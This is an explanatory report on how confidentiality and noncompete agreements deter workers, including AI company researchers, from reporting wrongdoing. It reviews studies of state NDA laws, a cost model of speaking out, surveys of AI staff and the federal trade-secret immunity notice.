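
Suppose an employer demands a five-year noncompete in a state where courts would accept one year. Workers who never challenge it stay away from competitors for five years. If a worker does challenge it, the judge reduces it to one year, which leaves the employer no worse off than if it had asked for one year at the start.

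In *Tillman v Egon Zehnder* (2019), an executive recruitment firm had banned a senior employee from being "engaged or concerned or interested" in a competing business for six months after leaving. The word "interested" would have stopped her from owning even a few shares in a competitor. The UK Supreme Court found this unreasonable, so it deleted "or interested" and upheld the rest of the noncompete.

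Trimming keeps an employer from losing a legitimate protection because its lawyer chose one word badly, and keeps a worker from escaping a fair restriction on a technicality. This matters even more for confidentiality agreements. If a judge struck down an AI company's whole NDA because it failed to exempt reports to regulators, the agreement would no longer stop employees from selling the company's trade secrets. Courts therefore usually set the agreement aside only for the protected report. As a result, a company that writes its NDA too broadly keeps all the protection it was entitled to, and the excess wording may still deter employees from speaking.

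Some judges refuse to rewrite a badly drafted term to make it enforceable. In *Broadley v. Mashpee Neck Marina* (2006), which Furth-Matzkin cites, a federal appeals court struck down a marina's overly broad liability waiver, noting that any competent lawyer could have written a narrower one that the court would have upheld. Courts in a few states, including Virginia, take a similar view of noncompetes. This approach gives employers a reason to draft carefully, but it sometimes voids terms that were mostly fair. According to *Substituting Invalid Contract Terms*, scholars have only recently begun to study what should replace a term that a court rejects.

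### Terms that nobody chose deliberately

An employer may also use an unenforceable term without intending to intimidate anyone. A company with staff in many states may want one contract for all of them, and a noncompete that is void in California may be valid in Florida. That would help explain why noncompetes are about as common in California as elsewhere, although employers may also use them there because they know the terms influence workers even when courts won't enforce them.

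Using one form nationwide can't be the whole explanation, because a company could add one sentence exempting employees in California. Landlords also use void terms, even in leases that are all subject to the same state's law. In an earlier study of 70 Massachusetts leases, Furth-Matzkin found that 73% contained at least one unenforceable clause.

Copying is a more likely explanation for many of these terms. Employers, like landlords, often start from a standard form. Cowgill and colleagues note that templates for hiring independent contractors often include a noncompete, and they collected more than 50 examples of broad noncompetes for temporary workers. A small business that downloads a template may know no more about the law than the person who signs it. Even a careful lawyer may not be able to predict how a court would treat a term if the legal test is vague and earlier rulings conflict.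 The lawyer then has an honest reason to include the term, because it might turn out to be valid.

These explanations are less convincing for a large AI company, which has lawyers who can check its contracts and usually knows which state or country each employee works in. They also explain only how a term got into a contract, not how the company later uses it. OpenAI's executives may not have thought about the clause on cancelling vested equity when they signed the documents, but by 2024 somebody at the company was using it to press departing employees to sign.

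## Do confidentiality agreements keep workers from reporting wrongdoing?

Confidentiality agreements probably keep some workers from reporting wrongdoing. The best evidence comes from three American states that stopped employers from using the agreements to hide unlawful conduct. Workers in those states then posted more critical reviews of their employers, and the press published more articles about companies headquartered there. Complaints to regulators seem to have risen too, although the evidence for this is weaker.

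Like GAO, these researchers mostly use "NDA" for non-disparagement agreements too, so their results don't show how much each promise contributes to the silence.

### Three states narrow the agreements

The main study is *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, by the economists Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2026). Starr also worked on the noncompete survey and the experiment with freelance recruiters. The study uses reviews from Glassdoor, a website where current and former employees anonymously rate their employers from one to five stars.

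After the #MeToo movement revealed how employers had used NDAs to hide sexual harassment, California, New Jersey and Illinois passed laws limiting these agreements. Several other states also acted, but mostly on sexual harassment alone. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) sets out how the three broader laws differ.

| State | In force from | What an NDA can no longer hide | Which agreements |
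|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1 January 2019 | Any unlawful act in the workplace | Those an employee must sign to get or keep a job, including older ones |
| New Jersey | 18 March 2019 | Discrimination, retaliation and harassment | New employment contracts and settlements |
| Illinois | 1 January 2020 | Discrimination, retaliation and harassment | New employment contracts that the employee had no chance to negotiate |

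None of the three laws changed the protection of trade secrets. An engineer in California could now write that a manager had harassed colleagues, but still could not describe an unreleased product.

To estimate a law's effect on reviews, researchers take the change in average ratings in states with the new law and subtract the change elsewhere. They subtract because something other than the law may have changed workers' opinions at the same time. Suppose average ratings fall by 0.10 stars in California after its law takes effect, and by 0.04 stars in states without one. The estimated effect of the law is a fall of 0.06 stars. This method works only if ratings in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the law, so researchers check whether they did in the years before it.

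*Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022), an earlier version of the Glassdoor study, notes that at about the same time, the three states raised their minimum wages and passed other measures to improve working life, such as harassment training. If these measures made workers happier, they could have hidden a fall in ratings. The researchers therefore also compared industries within each state. In 2017 the share of workers with an NDA ranged from 41% in construction to 70% in professional, scientific and technical services. If NDAs had been holding back criticism, ratings should have fallen further in professional services than in construction.

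### More critical reviews, and fewer hidden job titles

Ratings fell further where NDAs were more common. *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), a summary published by Sojourner's employer, the Upjohn Institute, gives slightly larger figures than the draft.

| Change after the laws | 2022 draft | Published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | About 5% lower | About 6% lower |
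| Mentions of harassment | 22% higher | 24% higher |
| Length of the "cons" section | 8% longer | About 8% longer |
| Advice to management | 3% higher | 6% higher |

The section for an employer's good points did not get longer, so people were not writing more about everything. Only about 1.9% of reviews in the draft's data mentioned harassment, so a 22% rise means roughly four more such reviews per thousand.

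In the published results, ratings fell mainly at employers that already had low ones, while the draft had also found falls at employers with above-average ratings. This difference matters for job seekers because, if NDAs mostly protect bad employers, they make those employers look more like good ones.

Workers also became more willing to give details that might identify them. Glassdoor asks reviewers for their job title but lets them leave it blank. In the draft, about 16% of people who gave three stars or fewer hid their title, and Sockin and colleagues estimated that the laws reduced this by about 23%. The drop was larger in reviews that mentioned harassment. This is useful evidence about fear, because complaining more would not by itself make people less careful about their identity. However, Glassdoor changed its review form on some devices in December 2018, just before California's law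 took effect, and fewer people hid their titles afterwards. The researchers saw similar shifts in other states and in industries with few NDAs, so the new form probably does not explain the whole result.

An NDA could deter even anonymous reviews, since employers may try to identify the reviewer. More than 100 employers have sued Glassdoor to find out who wrote about them, mostly without success. One employment lawyer quoted in the draft advised companies to send a reviewer a strong letter with a copy of the agreement, since the person might then delete the review. The draft also describes Pariss Athena, who spoke on a podcast about racism at a technology company where she had been an intern. When she later remembered her NDA, she asked the host to take the episode down.

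### How large is the effect on reviews?

The direction of the Glassdoor results is more certain than their size. The draft estimates how much more ratings fell for each extra percentage point of workers with an NDA, then multiplies that by 60, roughly the average percentage, to get a fall of about 0.16 stars. In effect, this compares an ordinary industry with one that has no NDAs, and the data contain no such industry.

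In a simpler comparison, limited to industries with many NDAs, ratings in the three states fell by a much smaller 0.04 stars, or 1.2%, relative to the rest of the country. That figure probably understates the effect, since other new laws may have been raising ratings in the same states. The larger figure is reliable only if those laws affected industries with few NDAs and industries with many in the same way, and they may not have. Minimum wages, for example, matter more in restaurants than in finance. But controlling for local earnings changed the estimates little, so wages are unlikely to explain the result.

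As another check, the researchers picked three states at random and analyzed ratings as if those states had passed the laws, repeating this 500 times. In about 5% of these trials, ratings appeared to fall by at least as much as they had after the real laws, so chance is an unlikely but not negligible explanation. California and Illinois each showed a clear fall in ratings when analyzed separately. New Jersey did not, but it had the narrowest law and supplied only 2.5% of the reviews.

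New reviewers wrote most of the reviews, so the laws may have attracted more critical people to the site. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same individuals also became harsher. Among people who reviewed more than one employer, the estimated fall was 11%.

### More news about companies

A tip to a journalist can reach people beyond the job seekers who read website reviews. Holstead and colleagues counted articles about 2,293 listed companies from 2018 to 2021 and compared companies headquartered in the three states with companies elsewhere. After the laws, companies in the three states each received 0.243 more articles per quarter than expected, or about one more per year. The average was 3.9 per quarter.

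The extra articles concerned legal trouble, crime and corporate social responsibility, which are the subjects one would expect if employees had begun to speak. Coverage of earnings, dividends and other financial matters did not change. The increase came from companies with many employees, where a source is harder to identify, and from companies that journalists already followed closely. Coverage also became more negative, and share prices reacted more strongly to bad news, which suggests investors were learning something new.

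The researchers also searched the articles for signs of employee sources. Articles that cited employees or unnamed people rose by 0.015 per company per quarter, or about six a year for every hundred companies. This increase is the most direct evidence that employees were talking to reporters, but it makes up only about a sixteenth of the additional coverage. It also includes articles that cite "people familiar with the matter", who might be lawyers or suppliers. Journalists often use an employee's information without saying so, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot observe most conversations between employees and reporters.

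Holstead and colleagues classified companies by headquarters, but a company based in California may employ most of its staff in Texas. This probably makes the effect look smaller than it was. Big Californian technology companies also faced growing public scrutiny in the same years for reasons unconnected with NDAs, which could make the effect look larger. The researchers reduced this second problem by comparing companies in the same industry and quarter, and they found an increase in each of the three states separately. The number of press releases, which companies write themselves, did not change.

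### More complaints to regulators

Reports to regulators are closer to the disclosures an AI employee with evidence of lawbreaking might make. In their 2022 draft, Sockin and colleagues found that sexual harassment charges filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission rose 26% after the three laws, compared with other states. Charges rose 33% among men and 16% among women, though the increase among women could be due to chance. Women's charges had already risen in the year before the laws, perhaps because public anger led to both the complaints and the laws. The commission's data don't identify industries, so the researchers could not compare industries where NDAs are common with those where they are rare, as they had for reviews.

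They also estimated that workplace inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in response to complaints rose by 43%, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The increase also began a year late, when workers had many more safety problems to complain about because of the pandemic. The figures for both agencies do not appear in the published abstract or the Upjohn Institute's summary, so they deserve less weight than the results on reviews.

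*Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety* (Cheng, Li and Yang, 2025) compared facilities in states that restricted NDAs with facilities elsewhere. It found a significant increase in OSHA inspections prompted by whistleblowers in the states with restrictions.

The law already protected such reports before the new state laws passed. The Astra ruling had established this for complaints to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and since 1970 federal law has forbidden employers to punish workers for complaining to OSHA. The state laws therefore did little to change whether an NDA could block a complaint to either agency. If more people complained anyway, some had probably been obeying a term that no court would have enforced against that complaint.

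*Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that worsening workplaces did not cause the rise in complaints. It studies laws in 13 states, including many of the narrower ones, and compares workplaces of the same company in states with and without the new laws. Safety and other working conditions improved in the states with new laws, and employers there filled vacancies faster. The paper is an early draft, but if it is right, people were reporting a larger share of wrongdoing, and employers had more reason to prevent it.

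### What agencies and advisers told GAO

GAO's March 2026 study is based on interviews rather than measurement. GAO interviewed officials from four federal agencies and the six outside organisations, which it found partly through referrals. Two of these organisations, Whistleblower Aid and the Government Accountability Project, represent whistleblowers and mainly see people who have at least considered coming forward.

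In its study, GAO says only that unenforceable NDAs "may have a chilling effect". It reports that "most" of the organisations, meaning at least four, said NDAs can discourage disclosures, but that "some", meaning two or three, said unclear or overly restrictive NDAs do deter employees. Citing the study as a finding that NDAs silence whistleblowers therefore overstates what GAO claimed.

The most concrete evidence came from the FTC. Its officials said that some witnesses the agency had already found cited an NDA as their reason for refusing to cooperate or for limiting their cooperation. GAO doesn't say how many there were, and some may have used the NDA as a polite excuse. But at least some seem to have obeyed terms that the agency considered unenforceable.

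FTC officials also described a problem with some NDAs that require the signer to tell the company about any contact with law enforcement. Witnesses have sometimes answered the agency's questions only after warning the company under investigation, which could then prepare its answers. The agency still got the information, but the NDA weakened the investigation. A study that counts only complaints would miss this effect.

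### Why the law mattered here but hardly mattered for noncompetes

The evidence on NDAs seems to conflict with the evidence on noncompetes. Workers with noncompetes behaved much the same whether or not their state enforced the agreements, which suggests that the law makes little difference, but workers with NDAs spoke more freely after three states changed the law.

The noncompete survey compared states at one point in time, and many of the differences between their laws were old. Few workers in California, for example, would have had a recent reason to learn about the state's long-standing ban. The NDA studies instead followed people through a legal change that was in the news. If workers act on what they believe the law to be, a new law could affect them more than an old one with similar terms.

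Publicity explains part of the change. The Star Tribune reported that Sojourner had not expected a large effect, because few employees seemed likely to have heard of the new rules. But news coverage of NDAs in the three states peaked in the year before each law took effect. When Sockin and colleagues accounted for this coverage, the estimated effect shrank by 20% for ratings and 27% for hidden job titles.

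Publicity could have contributed more than the researchers measured, because they counted only articles with "NDA" or a similar term in the title and missed what workers learned from colleagues, social media or their employer's announcements. The laws covered only unlawful conduct, but workers' ratings of career opportunities and senior management also fell. Workers may have gathered that NDAs had become weaker without learning exactly how. Another possibility is that employees who were angry about harassment rated their employer lower on everything.

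Publicity without a new law had a shorter effect. Ratings in industries with many NDAs fell in the same three states in the months after newspapers exposed the film producer Harvey Weinstein in October 2017. The drop faded well before the laws took effect, so the scandal alone does not explain what happened later.

Employers may also have rewritten their contracts. A recruit in 2020 whose new NDA openly permitted reports of harassment would have had no misleading term to obey. This would fit the noncompete evidence well, since workers would again be doing what their contracts said. The researchers could not test this directly because they could not see the contracts. After the laws, a larger share of reviews came from people who had been with their employer for a long time. Most of them would have signed their NDAs under the old rules, which suggests that rewriting is not the full explanation,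 although their employers might have sent them new forms or a notice.

Employers also responded by changing whom they hired. *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, by Chen, Ma and Zhang, examined more than 50,000 American startups and found that they hired about 8% fewer women after states weakened NDAs in sexual harassment cases. The drop was concentrated among junior women. Changes in hiring also affect who is there to write reviews or file complaints, which makes it harder to attribute every later difference to workers becoming less afraid.

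A third explanation is protection from retaliation. All three state laws also prohibited employers from punishing workers who spoke out, and New Jersey required employers that tried to enforce a forbidden term to pay the worker's legal fees. These provisions could help someone who already knew the NDA was unenforceable but still feared losing a job or paying for a lawsuit. Holstead and colleagues quote an Amazon employee who used Reddit, an anonymous discussion site, to describe discrimination and had avoided journalists for fear of being fired over an NDA. In a 2024 survey cited by deHaan and colleagues, employees who complied with aggressive NDAs mentioned the risk of litigation, lost severance pay, damage to their reputation and difficulty finding work.

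The available data can't be used to separate the effect of narrowing NDAs from the effect of protecting workers against retaliation, because each state did both on the same day. Comparing current with former employees helps a little, since a company cannot fire someone who has already left. In the Glassdoor draft, the estimated effect was somewhat larger for current employees, as one would expect if they feared dismissal, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. To measure the two effects separately, researchers would need a state that made only one of these changes.

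Posting an anonymous review is also less risky than changing jobs. A review takes a few minutes to write, and the employer may never learn who wrote it, so a slight reduction in fear could change a worker's mind. A worker who joins a competitor cannot hide the move, and the old employer has a strong reason to send a reminder of the noncompete. Even if both groups learned the law equally well, that knowledge would probably affect reviews more than job changes.

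Publicity therefore has the most direct support of the three explanations, but it accounts for only part of the measured effect, and the data don't show what explains the rest. The cause affects how long the change will last. The Glassdoor draft followed reviews only until June 2021, two and a half years after California's law took effect. If workers spoke up mainly because they had seen the law in the news, people hired years later may be as unaware of it as many Californians are of the state's ban on noncompetes.

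## How strong is the deterrent for an AI researcher?

The deterrent is probably strong for a researcher whose employer can withhold equity without going to court, and weaker for one who faces only a possible lawsuit. Nobody has measured the deterrent directly, so the best available estimate relies on a rough calculation, a comparison of AI researchers with the workers in the noncompete studies, and a few surveys of AI staff. The surveys suggest that contracts are one of several reasons staff stay silent.

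### A simple model of the cost of speaking

Suppose a former employee is thinking of disclosing something that a contract seems to forbid. The expected cost is:

Expected cost = P × (C + Q × L)

P is the employee's estimate of the chance that the company will act. C is the cost of a legal defence, win or lose. Q is how enforceable the employee believes the term to be, and L is what the employee loses if a court upholds it.

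In an illustrative case, an employee puts the chance of a lawsuit at one in five (P = 0.2), a defence would cost $300,000, and the loss would be $2 million. An employee who thinks the term is probably valid might set Q at 0.7, which makes the expected cost 0.2 × ($300,000 + $1.4 million), or $340,000. If a lawyer explains that the term is almost certainly void for this disclosure, Q might fall to 0.05 and the expected cost to $80,000. Of that, $60,000 is the expected cost of the defence, which stays the same however sure the employee is of winning.

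Correcting the mistake removes about three-quarters of the cost in this example. It might remove more, because people who think a term is void also tend to think a lawsuit is less likely. But the low value of Q is right only for disclosures that the law protects. Q should probably be high for an engineer who wants to give a newspaper confidential test results about a danger that breaks no law, and a good lawyer would tell the engineer that.

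An expected cost also understates the fear of someone who, like Daniel Kokotajlo, has most of their wealth at stake. The worst outcome here is a loss of $2.3 million, which a person may refuse to risk even if it is very unlikely.

### Losses that a company can impose without a court

The calculation changes if the company can withhold the equity without suing, as OpenAI threatened to do in its old exit documents. P becomes 1, because the employee loses the $2 million unless they sue to recover it.

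| Illustrative case | P | Q | Expected cost | Legal cost included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company must sue, employee thinks the term is valid | 0.2 | 0.7 | $340,000 | $60,000 |
| Company must sue, employee knows the term is probably void | 0.2 | 0.05 | $80,000 | $60,000 |
| Company withholds equity, employee knows the term is probably void | 1 | 0.05 | $400,000 | $300,000 |

An employee is therefore worse off if they know the law but have to sue for the equity than if they are wrong about the law but the company would have to sue them. Setting P at 1 assumes that the company penalises every critic. If it penalised half of them, the expected cost would be $200,000, still well above $80,000.

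The deterrent also depends on how much equity the employee has. A lawsuit over $200,000 of equity would cost more than the employee could recover, so they might not sue even if they were certain to win, unless a lawyer agreed to work for a share of the proceeds. An employee with $20 million would sue, but if doubt about the law left even a 5% chance of losing the equity, the expected loss would be $1 million.

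Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) write in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis of the proposed federal law of that name, that courts have allowed employees to recover lost equity as damages but have also called such damages speculative. The law is least settled for equity that has not yet vested. In *Shah v. Skillz*, a California appeal court held that stock options are not wages. A former employee whom the company excludes from a tender offer may have an even harder case, because they still own the shares and the company can cite documents that let it choose who sells. In that case, Q would be well above 0.05, although the loss might be a delay of some years rather than the whole $2 million.

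*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes equity at the leading AI companies as "both the paycheck and the leash". This has been less true of Anthropic since its stock market listing. Once its staff can sell their shares freely, the company would have to sue critics to penalize them financially, which in the example lowers the expected cost of speaking out from $400,000 to $80,000.

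Current employees can lose their jobs as well as equity they have earned. Dismissal ends their salary and usually any further vesting. It can also end the right to live in the United States for the many AI researchers who hold H-1B or other visas that depend on an employer's sponsorship. An H-1B worker who loses a job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Gitau and colleagues point out that the proposed federal law prohibits several kinds of retaliation but does not mention immigration status.

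Companies can also penalise people they don't employ. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, helped OpenAI test GPT-4 before its release and came to think the testing was inadequate. He took his concerns to the board, and by his account OpenAI dismissed him from the programme for it. An outside tester may have no equity to lose, but the company can withdraw their access to the model without asking a court to enforce any agreement to stay silent.

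### How AI researchers differ from the workers studied

AI researchers can afford a lawsuit better than most of the workers in the noncompete studies. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. That leaves roughly $240,000 to $310,000 in cash, so a $300,000 defence would cost about a year's cash pay before tax. A freelance recruiter earning $25 an hour could not pay that.

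Researchers are also hard to replace. Brookings' *Researchers united* suggests that AI technical staff "may be the most powerful workforce in modern history" and reports that lab executives privately agree. A company that sued a respected researcher for raising a safety concern might find it harder to hire others, which should lower P.

Those advantages may shrink once a researcher speaks out. A recruiter who upsets one client can look for another among thousands of firms, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. All of them have secrets, and some may hesitate to hire a person who has disclosed a competitor's. Karl Koch, who founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders with concerns, estimated that a few thousand people worldwide could see the most serious problems. In a group that small, a researcher's reputation spreads quickly.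 A researcher who resigns and publishes a test result may not get the job offers that protect someone who resigns quietly.

Winning in court does not undo the damage to a whistleblower's career. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla and later won two legal cases against the company. According to AIWI, he received about £10,000 in compensation and remains unemployed. The model excludes such losses because they occur whatever a court decides about the contract.

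Anonymity may also protect AI researchers less than it protected the workers who wrote Glassdoor reviews. AIWI summarises press reports that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff emails and Slack messages, and used it to work out which employees had seen leaked information that appeared in news stories. Hundreds of people could have written a complaint about a bad manager, but if only eight people saw a test result, the company has far fewer people to investigate. That number falls further as the company restricts internal access to information.

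Arbitration, where a contract requires it, pushes Q up, because an arbitrator's legal errors are so hard to correct.

The noncompete studies are therefore a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. A typical AI researcher has less reason than a recruiter to worry about legal fees, but far more reason to worry about losing equity or harming their career. The contract may do little to deter a former employee who has savings and has already sold their shares. A researcher on a visa whose wealth consists of private shares is in a much worse position than anyone in the recruiter experiment.

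### The public benefits and the speaker pays

An employee can get a better job by breaking a void noncompete, but most of the benefit of a safety warning goes to other people. If a disclosure would prevent $100 million of damage to the public at an expected cost of $80,000 to the employee, an employee who cared only about money would stay silent.

The SEC rewards whistleblowers, but only after a successful case under securities law. Without such a reward, people need another motive. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined well-known whistleblowing cases from 1978 to 2020 across 15 industries. At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, and eight had a financial motive.

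The deterrent probably keeps moderate concerns from the public more than extreme ones, even when the moderate concerns have better evidence. An engineer who believes that a model could kill millions of people may speak out despite the risk of losing $400,000. A colleague who has found a smaller problem, such as a safety test that the company described misleadingly, may not think it worth the risk.

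### Other reasons for silence

Some employees stay silent because they believe in the company. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both of acting irresponsibly. He said Anthropic's staff were well aware of the dangers but "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor would be as careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). An employee who agrees may think that a public warning would help a less careful competitor. Hiring can reinforce this belief. Brookings mentions an urge at some labs to recruit only "true believers".

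Loyalty to colleagues and financial self-interest can both discourage an employee from raising a safety concern. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that employees may censor themselves when everyone at the company gains from a product release or a rise in the company's value. Even if nobody has signed an agreement, an employee with $2 million in shares loses $20,000 if a warning lowers the share price by 1%, and so does each colleague with a similar holding.

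Fear of dismissal doesn't depend on a contract term either. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her former colleagues may not be able to either, so the case could deter those colleagues from raising concerns even if OpenAI's account is true.

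Other employees may be unsure that there is anything to report. In early results from an AIWI survey that Koch described on The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, about half of the respondents had little confidence in their ability to judge risks. An engineer who cannot judge how serious a flaw is also cannot tell whether California's SB 53 applies to reporting it. Sayidali and colleagues note that the law protects safety disclosures only if the danger is catastrophic, which means more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

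Some researchers may simply not be worried. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* analysed nearly 4,000 survey responses and found that most researchers were thinking about everyday misuse rather than human extinction. But that survey covered AI researchers in general. At the leading labs, more than 1,300 employees signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

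Beri and Baker tried to establish what had made 30 whistleblowers hesitate. At least 47% faced social pressure, at least 43% feared retaliation and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on a report. Only 17% clearly feared legal consequences, but the evidence was unclear for another 43%, so the true share could be as high as 60%. The sample also includes only people who spoke up, so it leaves out anyone silenced by a contract.

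### What it means that some insiders speak

The deterrent clearly does not stop everyone from speaking out. Coxon criticised two former employers by name, and two current Anthropic employees, Marks and Evan Hubinger, then supported parts of what he had written. Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligent AI. Biddle describes a wave of resignations by researchers with similar fears.

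These people mostly gave opinions and did not publish internal test results or emails. This roughly fits the contracts, since Anthropic had promised not to use non-disparagement terms against safety concerns but had kept its confidentiality agreements. This pattern does not prove that the promise freed them to speak, because several serious incidents in 2026 had also given them more to say, and people that senior may feel safe under almost any contract.

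More detailed disclosures tend to be anonymous. AIWI found 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders at AI companies anonymously told journalists about safety concerns. One group revealed that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its main models from months to days. The insiders' anonymity suggests that they feared some consequence, but it could have been a lawsuit, dismissal or the disapproval of colleagues.

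Signing a letter with 1,300 others is also safer, because a company can sue one critic or exclude one person from a share sale, but it can hardly do that to a large part of its research staff. P falls as more people speak out, so each employee has a reason to wait for others to go first.

### What surveys of AI staff have found

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. When asked why, 42% mentioned being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned losing equity or vesting.

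The 82% figure covers worries about a product's capability or accuracy as well as its safety, so it includes many concerns that would not count as whistleblowing. It also concerns internal meetings, and confidentiality agreements rarely stop employees from talking to colleagues on the same project, so most of this silence must have other causes. The answers about equity are more relevant because they show that many AI workers connect speaking up with losing shares. But that fear could come from a clause in an exit agreement or from the risk of being fired before the next vesting date.

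The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports similar findings from interviews with engineers in technology, finance and other industries. The engineers recognised problems in the systems they built but lacked the authority to fix them, and said that raising concerns harmed them professionally. The obstacles they described included deadlines and employers' rewards for speed.

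AIWI's survey is more relevant because it targeted staff at the leading AI companies. Koch reported that 55% of respondents did not know about an internal whistleblowing policy that their company claimed to have. More than 90% could not name an organisation that helps whistleblowers, and none were confident that the government would understand a report and act on it. The results were provisional, and AIWI distributed the survey partly through its own contacts, who may be more worried about these issues than their colleagues.

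The comments that AIWI collected from insiders also suggest that lawsuits aren't the main deterrent. One insider, quoted in AIWI's *Call on AI companies*, expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" from using official channels. Another felt uncomfortable even asking what the whistleblowing policy was. AIWI has since worked with Coventry University to develop a fuller anonymous survey of barriers to speaking up at six companies, and plans to publish a report.

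No published survey appears to have asked AI researchers for the numbers used in the model. A useful survey would ask what they had signed, how likely they thought a lawsuit was, and how much equity they believed the company could withhold. It would ask separately whether they thought a court would enforce the contract if they reported a concern to a regulator and if they spoke to the press. It would also ask whether they had ever kept a specific concern to themselves and whether they would have disclosed it without the contract. Former employees would be especially informative because they no longer fear dismissal but are still bound by many of the contract terms.

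## Does telling employees their rights remove the deterrent?

Telling employees their rights removes part of the deterrent. Workers who learn that their noncompete is void become more willing to join a competitor, but the noncompete still affects their decision, partly because the employer could sue them anyway. Employers often leave out the notices the law requires. A signed release should help more than a notice because the employer gives up its claim.

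### When researchers told workers the law

Prescott and Starr, whose survey found that most workers think void noncompetes are binding, also ran an experiment in which they gave employees accurate information about whether their noncompete was enforceable. This changed what the employees believed and what they expected to do, and those with unenforceable noncompetes became more open to jobs at competitors. But the information did "not appear to eliminate" the noncompete as a factor in deciding whether to take such a job. Starr (2023), in *Noncompete Clauses*, a guide for policymakers, explains that workers who knew the term was void still feared a lawsuit, or worried that breaking the contract would be wrong or would harm their reputation.

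The participants only said what they would do, and someone who has just read that a noncompete is void may feel bolder in a survey than after a warning from a real employer. The experiment may therefore overstate the benefit of information. It may also understate that benefit, because a few lines from a researcher carry less authority than a letter from the state. The result does not mean that most informed workers would turn down a new job, since a noncompete can be "a factor" even for someone who would take the job anyway.

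Telling people the law worked better in Furth-Matzkin's experiment with apartment leases, where few renters gave up their claim once they had learned it. The most likely reason is that a renter who asks a landlord for $200 risks only a refusal, while a worker who joins a competitor may have to pay for a lawyer.

Accurate information can also make people more cautious. Some employees wrongly think that courts in their state do not enforce noncompetes, and telling them the law would presumably make some of them less willing to leave. Similarly, an AI engineer may believe that whistleblower law protects anyone who takes a safety concern to a newspaper. A good notice would correct this mistake and might spare the engineer a lawsuit, but it would also make the public less likely to hear about the danger.

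### Why knowing the law is not enough

A notice can change how an employee expects a court to rule, but a legal defence would still cost the same. In the earlier illustration, lawyers' fees made up most of the expected cost for an employee who knew the law.

An employee who knows the law still can't be sure what the employer will do. Starr describes how Prudential Security made its guards promise not to work for a competitor within 100 miles, and to pay $100,000 if they did. A Michigan court found the noncompete unenforceable in 2019, but the company kept using it. A guard who had read the judgment would still have had good reason to expect trouble from the company.

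Other people may also act on a void term, and a notice to the worker does not inform them. Starr mentions a man in Washington State whose new employer dropped him when it found out about his noncompete, even though he earned too little for it to be enforceable. The survey of American workers found no evidence that competitors generally avoid people with noncompetes, so such cases may be rare. But a publisher's lawyers or another AI company could be similarly cautious about a researcher who speaks publicly about an AI company.

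A notice also has little effect on a sense of obligation. An employee who thinks "I gave my word" may understand the law and still feel bound. In everyday morality, the person who received a promise can release the one who made it, so an employer can end this obligation but a regulator or researcher cannot.

### The trade-secret notice

American employers already have to tell workers about some of their rights. The broadest of these duties dates from 2016 and concerns trade secrets. Under section 1833(b) of title 18 of the U.S. Code, a person is not liable under trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosures in documents filed under seal in a lawsuit.

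This immunity could protect an engineer who reports suspected fraud to the SEC, but not one who goes to a newspaper or reports a danger that breaks no law. It also does not excuse breaking into a computer system to get the evidence. Because the immunity is from trade secret law, the company might still try suing for breach of the NDA, and the engineer would then need another defence, such as public policy or the SEC's rules.

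Employers must mention the immunity in any contract covering confidential information that they signed or updated with an employee, contractor or consultant after 11 May 2016. The contract can instead refer to a separate policy on reporting suspected violations, if the employer has given the worker that policy. But workers may never read the policy, and AIWI's survey suggests that many AI staff do not know their company has one.

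An employer that leaves out the notice can still sue the worker for disclosing trade secrets. Under the federal statute, it loses only its chance to recover legal fees and exemplary damages (extra damages meant to punish deliberate wrongdoing). According to the National Law Review's *NDA Alert*, the employer might still recover both under state law.

This penalty applies only if the employer sues. Suppose a company omits the notice, and an engineer who has never heard of the immunity decides not to contact the SEC. The company has no reason to sue, so it faces no penalty, although the missing notice has kept the engineer silent.

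### The statement in federal employees' agreements

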